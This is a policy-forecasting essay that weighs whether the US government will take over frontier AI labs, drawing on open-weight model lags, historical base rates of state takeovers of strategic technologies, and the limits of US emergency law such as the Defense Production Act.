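Three or four important people then resign within a month, probably starting with the alignment researchers, whose work the order affects most. Their departures force reorganizations that slow down the rest of the company. The evidence that they would resign is indirect. Senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving over disagreements about safety. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). These cases show that AI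 researchers do leave over their convictions, but neither was a response to government coercion.

In the next step, after the resignations, investors fear political interference, the lab's valuation falls, and the lab struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on computing. This step has the most evidence, and most of it contradicts the prediction. However, Anthropic's executives did predict serious damage in their lawsuit over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts its use in federal contracting. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, published by The Standard, reports their declarations. The finance chief thought the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars and make it more expensive to raise funds. More than 100 business customers had contacted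 the company with concerns, and one financial technology firm had halved a $10 million contract.

Those customers were real, but the larger forecasts came from a company trying to persuade a judge that it was suffering irreparable harm. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US the day after the dispute, according to an article republished by LightSource. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft's lawyers had decided the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. The aggregator Particle News put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $14 billion in February and $47 billion a few months later, when a funding round valued the company at about $965 billion. The record share offering followed in November. Growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45% over three months, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to strong competition from OpenAI and a poor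 reception for several of Anthropic's models.

The pressure on Anthropic went beyond lost Pentagon sales. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of its models, and the company disabled them for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. Investors saw that the government could take a frontier lab's best products off the market, at least briefly, and still paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares. They may have expected the courts or a political settlement to prevent anything worse, so their investment is weak evidence of how they would react to an order to retrain a model or replace the board.

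The essay's conclusion is also conjecture. In it, the government guarantees the failing lab's debts and computing contracts in exchange for board seats, closer supervision and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, the pay packages lose their value, and customers leave for faster competitors. The state ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. Anthropic is nowhere near needing such a rescue, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand before its share offering. But its computing commitments far exceed its cash, so a long collapse in revenue could eventually make a bailout necessary.

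These events weaken the claim that any coercion starts a downward spiral, and so make moderate forms of operational control more likely. But forcing researchers to build something they object to could still drive the best of them away. This objection is stronger against the seizure of one lab than against Aschenbrenner's merger of all of them, because researchers who resigned from a merged project would have no American rival to join. Some might still move abroad or stop working on frontier AI.

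The objections from cost and talent also partly offset each other, because coercion that badly damaged a lab would also make it cheap to buy. Governments would have less reason to buy a damaged lab, but one might still do so to prevent a financial crisis or keep the model weights away from China.

### Would fear sweep the obstacles away?

One reader of Convergence's essay replied that its objections treat AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that if American leaders became extremely worried about superintelligence, they would work out the economic and legal problems and impose full nationalization or something practically indistinguishable from it. On this view, the labs' market value matters much less than how worried the government is.

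Convergence accepted part of this, but answered that a frightened government would mainly want control over particular things, such as cyberweapons and exports to China, and could get it without the trouble of owning a lab. It also expected officials to take perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and to try milder measures in the meantime. Whether the government went further would depend partly on whether those measures worked. If those years began in 2024, they would end between 2027 and 2029, which overlaps with Aschenbrenner's window for a government project.

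The reply is convincing about money and norms. Congress found the money quickly during the pandemic, and a party that dislikes state ownership can make an exception for an emergency. Legal resistance would probably delay a determined government more than stop it. In Anthropic's case, a district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, and a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain-risk designation in September. But fear would not give officials the researchers' unwritten knowledge. Some researchers might cooperate if they were as afraid as the officials of what would happen without them, but a government that had just overruled their objections could not count on that.

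Automated research could eventually remove this last obstacle, as jhallard acknowledges. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee AI systems that do most of the research would be more like a defense contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. The government could therefore wait to take control until resignations no longer mattered. Anthropic told investors that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to fully automate AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

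It is uncertain how far automation will reduce the staff's power. The last 50 researchers might be the ones whose judgment no model can replace, in which case they would keep enormous leverage. Waiting for automation is also dangerous for the state if Aschenbrenner is right that a chief executive with superintelligence could defy it. And a government that seized an automated lab might find that the AI systems doing the research had been trained to refuse some requests. It would then again have to order a new model, with fewer people left who knew how to make one.

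### What evidence would decide it

The reply to Convergence concerns how very frightened leaders would act, so the best test would be a president who publicly treated superintelligence as a threat to national survival. If the government still relied on contracts and negotiated access a year or two later, the obstacles would have prevented nationalization despite that fear. If Congress quickly funded a state-led project, or the president replaced a lab's management and the courts allowed it, Convergence's objections would have failed in the situation that matters most for the forecast.

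The talent objection could be tested sooner. A government order to train a model against a lab's wishes would show whether senior researchers resign and whether the lab's next models are late compared with its competitors'. If a lab lost much of its senior research staff for reasons unrelated to the government, but stayed at the frontier with the help of its own models, a government would also have much less reason to fear that seizing a lab would ruin it.

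## Objections from open-weight models and fast diffusion

A government could successfully take over a frontier lab and still not have a monopoly, because another developer might soon release an equally capable model for free. Several companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No government can recall these models, because existing copies keep working even if the developer stops distributing them, and users can remove their safeguards. If open models are only slightly behind the frontier, seizing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the US government only a temporary lead.

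### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on a common scale.

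The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. This lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

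The research group Epoch AI found that, on its own index, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open model with earlier closed ones, and counted the open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

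These figures probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The closed labs may also have stronger models they haven't released.

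Hacking ability matters more to a defense ministry than average performance across many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in mid-2026, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from narrow tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require many steps in sequence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

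It is less clear whether the gap is closing. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that it shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated the trend to predict that open models would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind that day. The studies do agree that the lag is a matter of months.

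### Aschenbrenner's couple of years

Aschenbrenner expected a much longer lag. In a footnote to the chapter on The Project in *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that people overrate the importance of open source as AGI approaches. Training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the labs had stopped publishing their best methods, so there would be "2-3 or so leading players". Open models would still spread the benefits of AI widely, but lag "a couple years behind". In the security chapter, he predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models.

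Aschenbrenner was roughly right that a few companies would lead, but open-weight models trail them by three to ten months, well short of the two years he predicted. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades this prediction as wrong and argues that the error weakens the case for The Project. If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, locking down the labs only delays access. The scorecard would reconsider the grade if the lag grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

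The verdict is a little harsh, because the prediction was conditional. Aschenbrenner thought American labs would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. He expected that without much better security, China would steal the key methods and match US capabilities, so a short lag is compatible with his warning.

Open developers may also have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The scorecard finds allegations of this credible and argues that they strengthen its case, because a lead that others can cheaply distill will not last. This holds while the labs sell access to their models. A government project that kept its models secret would give outsiders no answers to train on, so the lag behind it could be longer than today's, though nobody knows by how much. The technology could still spread through theft.

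### What a head start is worth

Suppose a lab builds a model that can find flaws in a rival's military networks, and the US government takes control of the lab and keeps the model secret. American forces need *T* months to turn the flaws into a usable weapon. The rival gets an equally good open model after *L* months, then needs *R* months to find and fix the flaws. The US can use the weapon from month *T* until month *L* + *R*, so its advantage lasts *L* + *R* − *T* months. If that number is zero or less, the rival has fixed the flaws by the time the weapon is ready.

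The table gives the length of the advantage in months, with invented values for *T* and *R*.

| Lag (*L*) | US needs 9 months, rival fixes flaws at once | Both need 9 months | US needs 1 month, rival fixes flaws at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 24 months | 15 | 24 | 23 |

With the two-year lag that Aschenbrenner expected, control of the lab gives the government more than a year of advantage in every column. With a three-month lag, it gives at most three months, and none if the weapon is slow to build and the defense is quick. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's objection that armed forces adopt breakthroughs slowly is weaker if the rival's forces are just as slow, because the leader then keeps its whole head start, as the middle column shows.

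In the example, the lag starts when the lab has the model. Raschka counts from the later date when a closed model becomes publicly available, so a government with early access would have somewhat more time than his figures suggest.

Taking control of every American lab would not necessarily make open models lag further behind. Washington could forbid Amazon to release the next Ergo, but the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and would still be about three months behind. A government might also get the same head start without a takeover, by persuading a lab to delay a release, as the White House tried to do with Mythos.

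### When a few months are enough

One reply is that even a short lead could decide a war. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because systems might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time.

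He imagines automated researchers making a decade's progress in a year. At that speed, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the normal rate. Open-model developers would also speed up once their own models could do the research, but they would start later and remain behind for as long as the acceleration lasted. A lag that looks trivial in 2026 could therefore matter a great deal in 2028.

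This reply works well for software but less well for hardware. A superhuman hacking system could be ready for use within weeks, as in the last column of the table, but three months is a short time to manufacture and deploy drones and missile defenses. The reply also depends on a rapid intelligence explosion. If progress continues at roughly its recent speed, a three-month lead will be only about as large an advantage as it is today.

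A short lead can also be useful for defense. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The government can get this benefit without running the labs, as long as the labs give hospitals, banks and software companies early access.

### Computing power is harder to copy

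Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people can run it. The model has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at one byte each, they would take up about three terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A state that controls the largest data centers can also run many more copies of a model than its rivals and use them for research.

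How much protection the hardware barrier gives depends on the task. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A criminal group can afford that, but it couldn't afford to run a million automated scientists for a year. The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

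Computing power therefore gives the US a better chance of a lasting advantage over China than secrecy about models does. Aschenbrenner was less sure of this advantage, because he thought China could make good enough chips and might outbuild the US in electricity. The analyst Neil Shah said in Fortune in June 2026 that export controls had kept China from the cutting edge, but that it had its own chips and software. If the advantage does depend on chips, the government has a reason to control chip exports and perhaps data centers, but it already restricts exports without owning Nvidia.

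A takeover could even deprive the labs of one of their advantages over open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A secret project with a few thousand cleared users would have much less feedback to learn from than a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

### Would diffusion make the state give up or clamp down?

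Officials who cannot have a monopoly might want more control, although the objection assumes they will lose interest in it. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that modern states are far more powerful than the ones that failed to contain the printing press, and that they will drop their commitment to liberty and economic diffusion once a danger is visible enough. He regards the Crypto Wars, in which the US government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption, as a rare case in which a modern state could not lock down a technology. Short lags also make early action more urgent because, as AISI points out, a developer can never withdraw a model's weights after releasing them.

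Leicht may well be right about the motive, but while the US government can stop American companies from publishing weights, it has no such power over Moonshot. It could forbid Americans to use Chinese models, but that would do little to stop foreign armies and hackers from using them. Encryption is an awkward precedent for him because it is also software that anyone can copy. Officials had not reacted in this way by August 2026, when The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk covered certain closed frontier models but apparently not open ones.

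Still, the forecast could be right even if a takeover failed to achieve its purpose. A frightened government might seize the labs and then find it had gained only a few months. Although the short lag of open models is a strong reason to expect a takeover to disappoint the government, it is less reason to doubt that the government would try. A commenter on the two-year scorecard argues that open models are in any case too far behind to make an arms race less urgent.

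### Pushing customers towards China

American intervention could also strengthen the competitors that make a monopoly impossible. The Cairo Review argues that as Washington gains leverage over the labs, open models become more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because users see them as less vulnerable to American decisions. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Saif Khan, a former US official, said in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

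Some evidence suggests that sellers expected the same. An article in Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". The article argues that the damage to trust will be hard to repair, even though the government reversed the restriction.

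It is harder to show that many customers switched. Fortune reported on 16 June that, in the previous week, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, all came from Chinese companies. Most of that use probably predates the restriction, and price explains much of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Some buyers also care about control. Another Lawfare article quotes a Malaysian description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", but warns that the promise that they come without conditions may not last.

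A full takeover would give foreign customers a stronger reason to leave than a temporary restriction did, because the US government would make every later decision about access. Their payments help fund the American labs' computing, so if they left, the government would have to replace that money or accept a smaller lead.

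## How often states have taken over strategic technologies

Forecasters can make a starting estimate for AI from how often governments have taken over powerful new technologies in the past, which is called the base rate. The base rate depends on which past cases they count as comparable, called the reference class.

The ten technologies in the table below all have important civilian and military uses, and the table covers only what the US government did with them. The three outcomes are defined slightly differently here because some of these technologies began with no company to take over. *Ownership* means the government owned most of the facilities or a controlling share of a leading firm. *Operational control* means it could overrule the managers of at least one leading firm, which could be a contractor. A *government project* means a single state-led effort dominated American work on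 the technology for a time.

The details of the radio and aircraft seizures come mainly from Thomas Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. Hanna is sympathetic to public ownership and counts a change in either ownership or control as nationalization. His history lists takeovers but not the technologies that the government left alone, so it cannot show how often the government took over strategic technologies.

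| Technology | Who had it before | What the government did | How long | War | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | No industry, only research laboratories | Ran the bomb project from 1942; owned all fissionable material from 1946 | Owned the material until 1964 | World War II | Ownership, control, project |
| Radio | Private companies | Navy ran or closed the stations from April 1917 and bought many of them in 1918 | About 3 years | World War I | Ownership, control |
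| Aircraft | Private companies | Army and Navy seized several factories in 1941 and 1942 | Weeks or months | World War II | Control |
| Synthetic rubber | A few companies with tiny output | Built about 50 plants, which private companies ran | From 1942 to 1955 | World War II | Ownership, control, project |
| Computers | University and company laboratories | Army commissioned ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1943 | About 3 years | World War II | Project |
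| Semiconductors | Bell Labs, then other companies | Bought early chips, restricted exports, took about 10% of Intel in 2025 | No takeover | Cold War and after | None |
| Cryptography | Intelligence agencies, joined by universities and companies in the 1970s | Restricted exports, mostly until 2000 | No takeover | Cold War and after | None |
| Communications satellites | AT&T and government agencies | Chartered a private company, Comsat, in 1962 | No takeover | Cold War | None |
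| Space launch | No industry, only military missile teams | Decided what flew, on rockets that contractors built | From 1958 to the 1980s | Cold War | Control, project |
| Genetic engineering | Universities, then start-ups | Set safety rules for federally funded laboratories from 1976 | No takeover | Cold War and after | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Army seized a North American Aviation factory in June 1941, six months before the US entered the war, to deal with a strike, not to change what the company built. But in 1942 the Navy seized Brewster Aeronautical, which was failing to deliver planes, and returned it under new management. Comsat does not count as a takeover here because twelve of its fifteen directors answered to private shareholders. It could count as one, since the president appointed the other three and Congress gave the new company the international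 satellite business just after AT&T had launched its own satellite, Telstar.

The next table shows how often each outcome occurred, both for all the technologies and without those that the government controlled during a world war or that began inside government. The technologies that began inside government are nuclear energy, computers, space launch and cryptography.

| Technologies included | Number | Ownership | Operational control | Government project |
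|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Without world-war cases | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without those born inside government | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Without either | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The US government took over half of the privately developed technologies in some form, but only during a world war or just before entering one. Other countries have been less reluctant in peacetime. France nationalized much of its military aircraft industry in 1936 and 1937, and Britain nationalized the bankrupt engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971 and most of its aircraft industry in 1977. The lack of US takeovers at other times is therefore probably due as much to American politics as to the technologies.

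### From counts to a probability

The last row is the closest match to AI in December 2026, because frontier labs are private companies and the US is not fighting a world war. If something happened in *k* of *n* past cases, Laplace's rule estimates its chance in the next case as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule adds one imaginary case in which it happened and one in which it did not, so the estimate is above zero even if it never happened in the past cases. With *k* = 0 and *n* = 3, the estimate is 1/5, or 20%, for each of the three outcomes.

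Most of that 20% comes from the two imaginary cases. The rule gives 50% with no history, and three cases are too few to change that estimate much. The same assumptions leave a 5% chance that the true rate is above 53%. If Comsat is counted as operational control, the estimate for that outcome doubles to 40%.

A major war would change the estimate a great deal. All three of the privately developed technologies in the wartime group ended up under some government control, which gives 4/5, or 80%. That is too high, because the table includes only the war in which the government took over each technology. The government left aircraft makers in private hands in World War I and broadcasting networks in World War II. Counting those as separate cases gives three takeovers in five, which lowers the estimate to 4/7, or 57%.

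Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that AI is a random draw from the same set, but neither assumption is true. The wartime takeovers come from only two wars, and a government that has just seized one industry will find it easier to seize the next. People who list technologies with state takeovers in mind will think of the atomic bomb sooner than the laser or the lithium battery, so their lists make takeovers look more common than they are.

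The 20% also has no deadline, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast runs only to the end of 2028. Counting years instead of technologies gives a much lower figure. Since 1946, the six privately developed industries in the table have together spent roughly 420 years in private hands without a takeover. From this, Laplace's rule gives any one industry about a 0.24% chance of being taken over in a given year, or 0.5% over two years. This is surely too low for AI, because in most of those years nobody in power was considering a takeover. Short of a major war, the historical cases are compatible with a probability anywhere from about 1% to 40%. The low end is more suitable for a takeover by 2028, and the high end for one at any time.

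### Why other base rates are higher

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports higher figures, based on 35 American innovations. The government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies in the data, 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78% of the megaprojects. It led 23% of past advances in AI.

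An innovation counts as government-led if the government decided when development started and stopped and acquired the result. This includes technologies that the state paid for from the beginning as well as those it took from companies. The paper defines nationalization differently, as a project that begins in a private lab and finishes in a government one. None of the 35 innovations fits that definition, so Laplace's rule gives nationalization a probability of 1/37, or about 3%.

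Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed these data to eleven forecasters and policy experts. Weighting the five classes equally implied a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. Eight raised their estimates after seeing the data, mostly by small amounts. The group's final estimates averaged 34% for a government project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that it first appears in the US by 2035. They gave nationalization 4%. They evidently thought that AI differed from the historical cases in ways that made a government project less likely, and several cited the government's lack of expertise and its preference for private development.

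*Will the US government control the first AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an earlier, unpublished data set by Anderson-Samways. It finds that the government controlled about 28% of important innovations, with a rate of 35% for those developed during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% for the rest. This difference is in the same direction as in the table above, but some of the cases have little to do with taking over companies. For example, one innovation counted as government-controlled is the first synthetic virus, which a small university team made in 2002 with Pentagon funding.

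The two studies also disagree about how the government usually runs the projects it leads. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms, while the forum post estimates that contractors completed only 22% of the innovations that the government controlled. The post counts people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, even if a university or company also employed them. If researchers can't agree whether the best-known case was a government laboratory or a set of contracts, small differences between these percentages mean little.

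### The state did not take the bomb from anyone

When the Army took charge of developing the atomic bomb in 1942, university physicists were doing the research and no company was selling nuclear energy. The project cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3% of GDP over 1943 to 1945. The government hired large companies to build and run the plants, including DuPont, which agreed to a fee of one dollar for its work on plutonium. The government had no shareholders to buy out and no customers to keep supplying, and the physicists could not leave for a private company building its own bomb.

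A frontier lab has all of these, so the Manhattan Project is good evidence that the US can organize a huge secret program but almost no evidence that it would seize a mature industry. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the lack of state involvement in AI a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. This is right about the first two, but telecommunications is a weaker example because the American telephone network was private except for about a year around the end of World War I.

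Nuclear technology also has fewer uses than AI. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, rated seven technologies for economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use to find good comparisons for AI. Nuclear technology scored high on the first two but low on breadth, and she chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography for her case studies. The US government led space launch from the start, but it never took over biotechnology companies or firms that sold encryption.

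Peacetime takeovers may have been so rare partly because a government that pays for much of a country's research can steer it without seizing anything. By Leung's figures, the Defense Department accounted for 40% of American research and development spending in 1987 but less than 20% by 2013. Frontier labs get most of their money elsewhere, so officials have less financial leverage over them than their predecessors had over earlier research. The low peacetime rate may therefore understate the chance of coercion, though it is hard to say by how much.

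The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is a better precedent for the forecast than the Manhattan Project itself. It became law in peacetime, in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The act made the new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of every facility that could produce enough fissionable material for a weapon. The commission also took ownership of all such material, whoever had made it, and owed compensation to any private owner. Companies could still operate the plants under contract, subject to frequent inspections and the commission's security rules.

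Here Congress did what Aschenbrenner expects with AI and decided that a technology was too dangerous for private ownership. But it excluded private owners before much of an industry existed. Congress was more cautious with uranium mining, where companies were already at work. It required licenses to transfer the ore after it was mined and let the commission buy or requisition supplies, but did not declare all uranium ore to be state property.

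Congress later loosened the government's control of nuclear fuel too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own licensed reactors but kept the fuel in government ownership. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, records that Congress repealed the ownership rule in 1964. The government kept its power to regulate the material. By then there was a private nuclear industry that could lobby for the change, just as there is already a private AI industry.

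### What happened to existing companies in wartime

Radio is the best example of the US government taking a young strategic technology from private companies. On the day the US declared war on Germany in April 1917, President Wilson used a 1912 law to put radio under Navy control. The Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and shut down the rest, along with all amateur stations. It also overrode patents to speed up innovation, and in 1918 it bought stations and patents from Federal Telegraph and American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company.

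Wilson and his Navy secretary wanted to make the government's radio monopoly permanent, but Congress did not pass their bill after the war or another attempt in 1919. The Navy still refused to return the industry to its previous owners because of their foreign connections. Instead, it helped transfer the industry to RCA, a new American company with close ties to General Electric.

The railroad takeover followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Hanna cites an estimate that the railroads made up about a twelfth of the American economy. The government first tried to coordinate them through a board, but some companies refused to cooperate, and in December 1917 Wilson took control of nearly all of them. Shareholders kept their property and received rent equal to the railroads' average operating income over the previous three years. Most companies considered this fair or even generous,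 and few resisted. In 1920 Congress returned the railroads to private management and rejected a union-backed plan to buy them.

This weakens the objection that AI companies are too big to take over, because the US government controlled an enormous industry without buying it. The owners of a frontier lab would be harder to satisfy. Investors value these companies mainly for their expected future profits, so rent based on past income would offer them very little, and they would have good reason to fight in court.

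The synthetic rubber program looks most like the joint venture that Aschenbrenner describes. By early 1942, Japan had cut off most of the natural rubber supply. Rival American companies agreed to share patents and research, and they ran plants that the government paid for and eventually sold in 1955. The program shows that competitors can merge their efforts in an emergency while remaining separate companies. But the government had to pay because private investors had little reason to build factories that might be worthless once natural rubber returned, whereas AI companies have had no such difficulty raising money.

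Most seizures in World War II had nothing to do with controlling a technology. Hanna's table of the seizures has 64 entries, including coal mines, textile mills and a department store chain. Most of the cases he describes arose from labor disputes. The government often changed little. When it seized the railroads in late 1943 to prevent a strike, it made their presidents colonels, left them in charge, and returned the companies after 19 days.

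A few lesser-known seizures in World War I are closer to a dispute between the Pentagon and an AI lab. Liberty Ordnance and Mosler Safe were unwilling or unable to supply war materials at a reasonable price, so the government seized them and paid other private companies to run them. Changing the management worked for factories, where one competent manager could replace another, but it would be riskier at a lab whose researchers might leave with the old managers.

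The steel seizure of 1952 shows how much harder a takeover became without a declared world war. On 8 April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued at once, and much of Congress and the press took their side. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, and he returned the mills. About 600,000 steelworkers then went on strike for seven weeks. Truman considered seizing the mills again under an existing act of Congress, but the companies and the union settled first.

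## What US emergency law would let the government do

The law that Truman considered using to seize the steel mills a second time is still in force. A president could use it, or several other laws, against a frontier lab without new legislation. The table lists what each law covers and the most the government could plausibly get from it.

| Law | What it reaches | Example of its use | Most it could yield |
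|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Orders, services, facilities | Rationing metals in the Korean War | Control over who gets a model or computing power |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Producers that need money | Buying shares in a rare-earth mining company, 2025 | A negotiated stake, or part of a project's funding |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Information, cooperation between rivals | Reporting rules for AI labs, 2023 | Legal cover for a joint project |
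| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Military orders, then the plant | Apparently no seizures | Temporary operational control |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Property and deals with a foreign interest | Sanctions | A veto over foreign deals |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Radio stations and wire networks | Radio controls in World War II | Control of a lab's connections |
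| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications | A secrecy order on a cipher device, 1978 | None of the three outcomes |
| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Patents and copyrights | Buying cheap antibiotics around 1960 | None of the three outcomes |
| Export controls | Weights, technical knowledge, foreign staff | Restrictions on two Anthropic models, 2026 | A veto over some releases |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Federal contracts | Anthropic's designation, 2026 | None of the three outcomes |

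None of these laws lets the government take ownership of an American lab against its will.

### Going to the front of the queue

Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term is the stronger deterrent for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $10,000 about every five seconds.

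The Pentagon regularly uses the first power, including for software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a University of Minnesota law professor. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when officials divided aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories.

A president who wanted a government AI project might find allocation most useful for obtaining computing capacity. Officials could tell cloud companies to reserve data centers for the project, which would be fairly similar to the Korean War rationing. To control the general civilian market for AI chips, the president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

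The government could not use Title I of the Defense Production Act to force researchers to work on AGI, because Congress excluded employment contracts from it. Officials below cabinet rank also cannot use it to make a company help with chemical or biological weapons.

### Could the president order a different model?

Lawyers disagree about whether Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand something a company does not already make. The question became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose contract barred using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

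Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view. Baker himself thinks that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly and that it did not. The regulations partly support him. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply. Under FEMA's own guide for contractors, a business likewise has to accept orders only for things it normally sells.

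Much therefore depends on what counts as a new product. If the government wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the weights are identical, that only the terms of sale differ, and that the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the question is open but that the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

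An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused such tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. But courts are skeptical when officials derive vast powers from ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court had recently used that principle to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The First Amendment might also protect training a model if it is a form of editorial choice, though the Supreme Court has not settled this.

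The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law that fills procedural gaps, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. So the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple, but it could still lose.

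Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described the Pentagon's threat as an attempt to compel a redesign of the model's safety architecture. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted the contractual limits removed. If he is right, the government had the better legal argument but would have gained less from winning, because the model's training would still have made it refuse some requests. A demand for a copy of the weights would face the same objection as a demand for retraining, because closed labs sell access to their models, not the weights.

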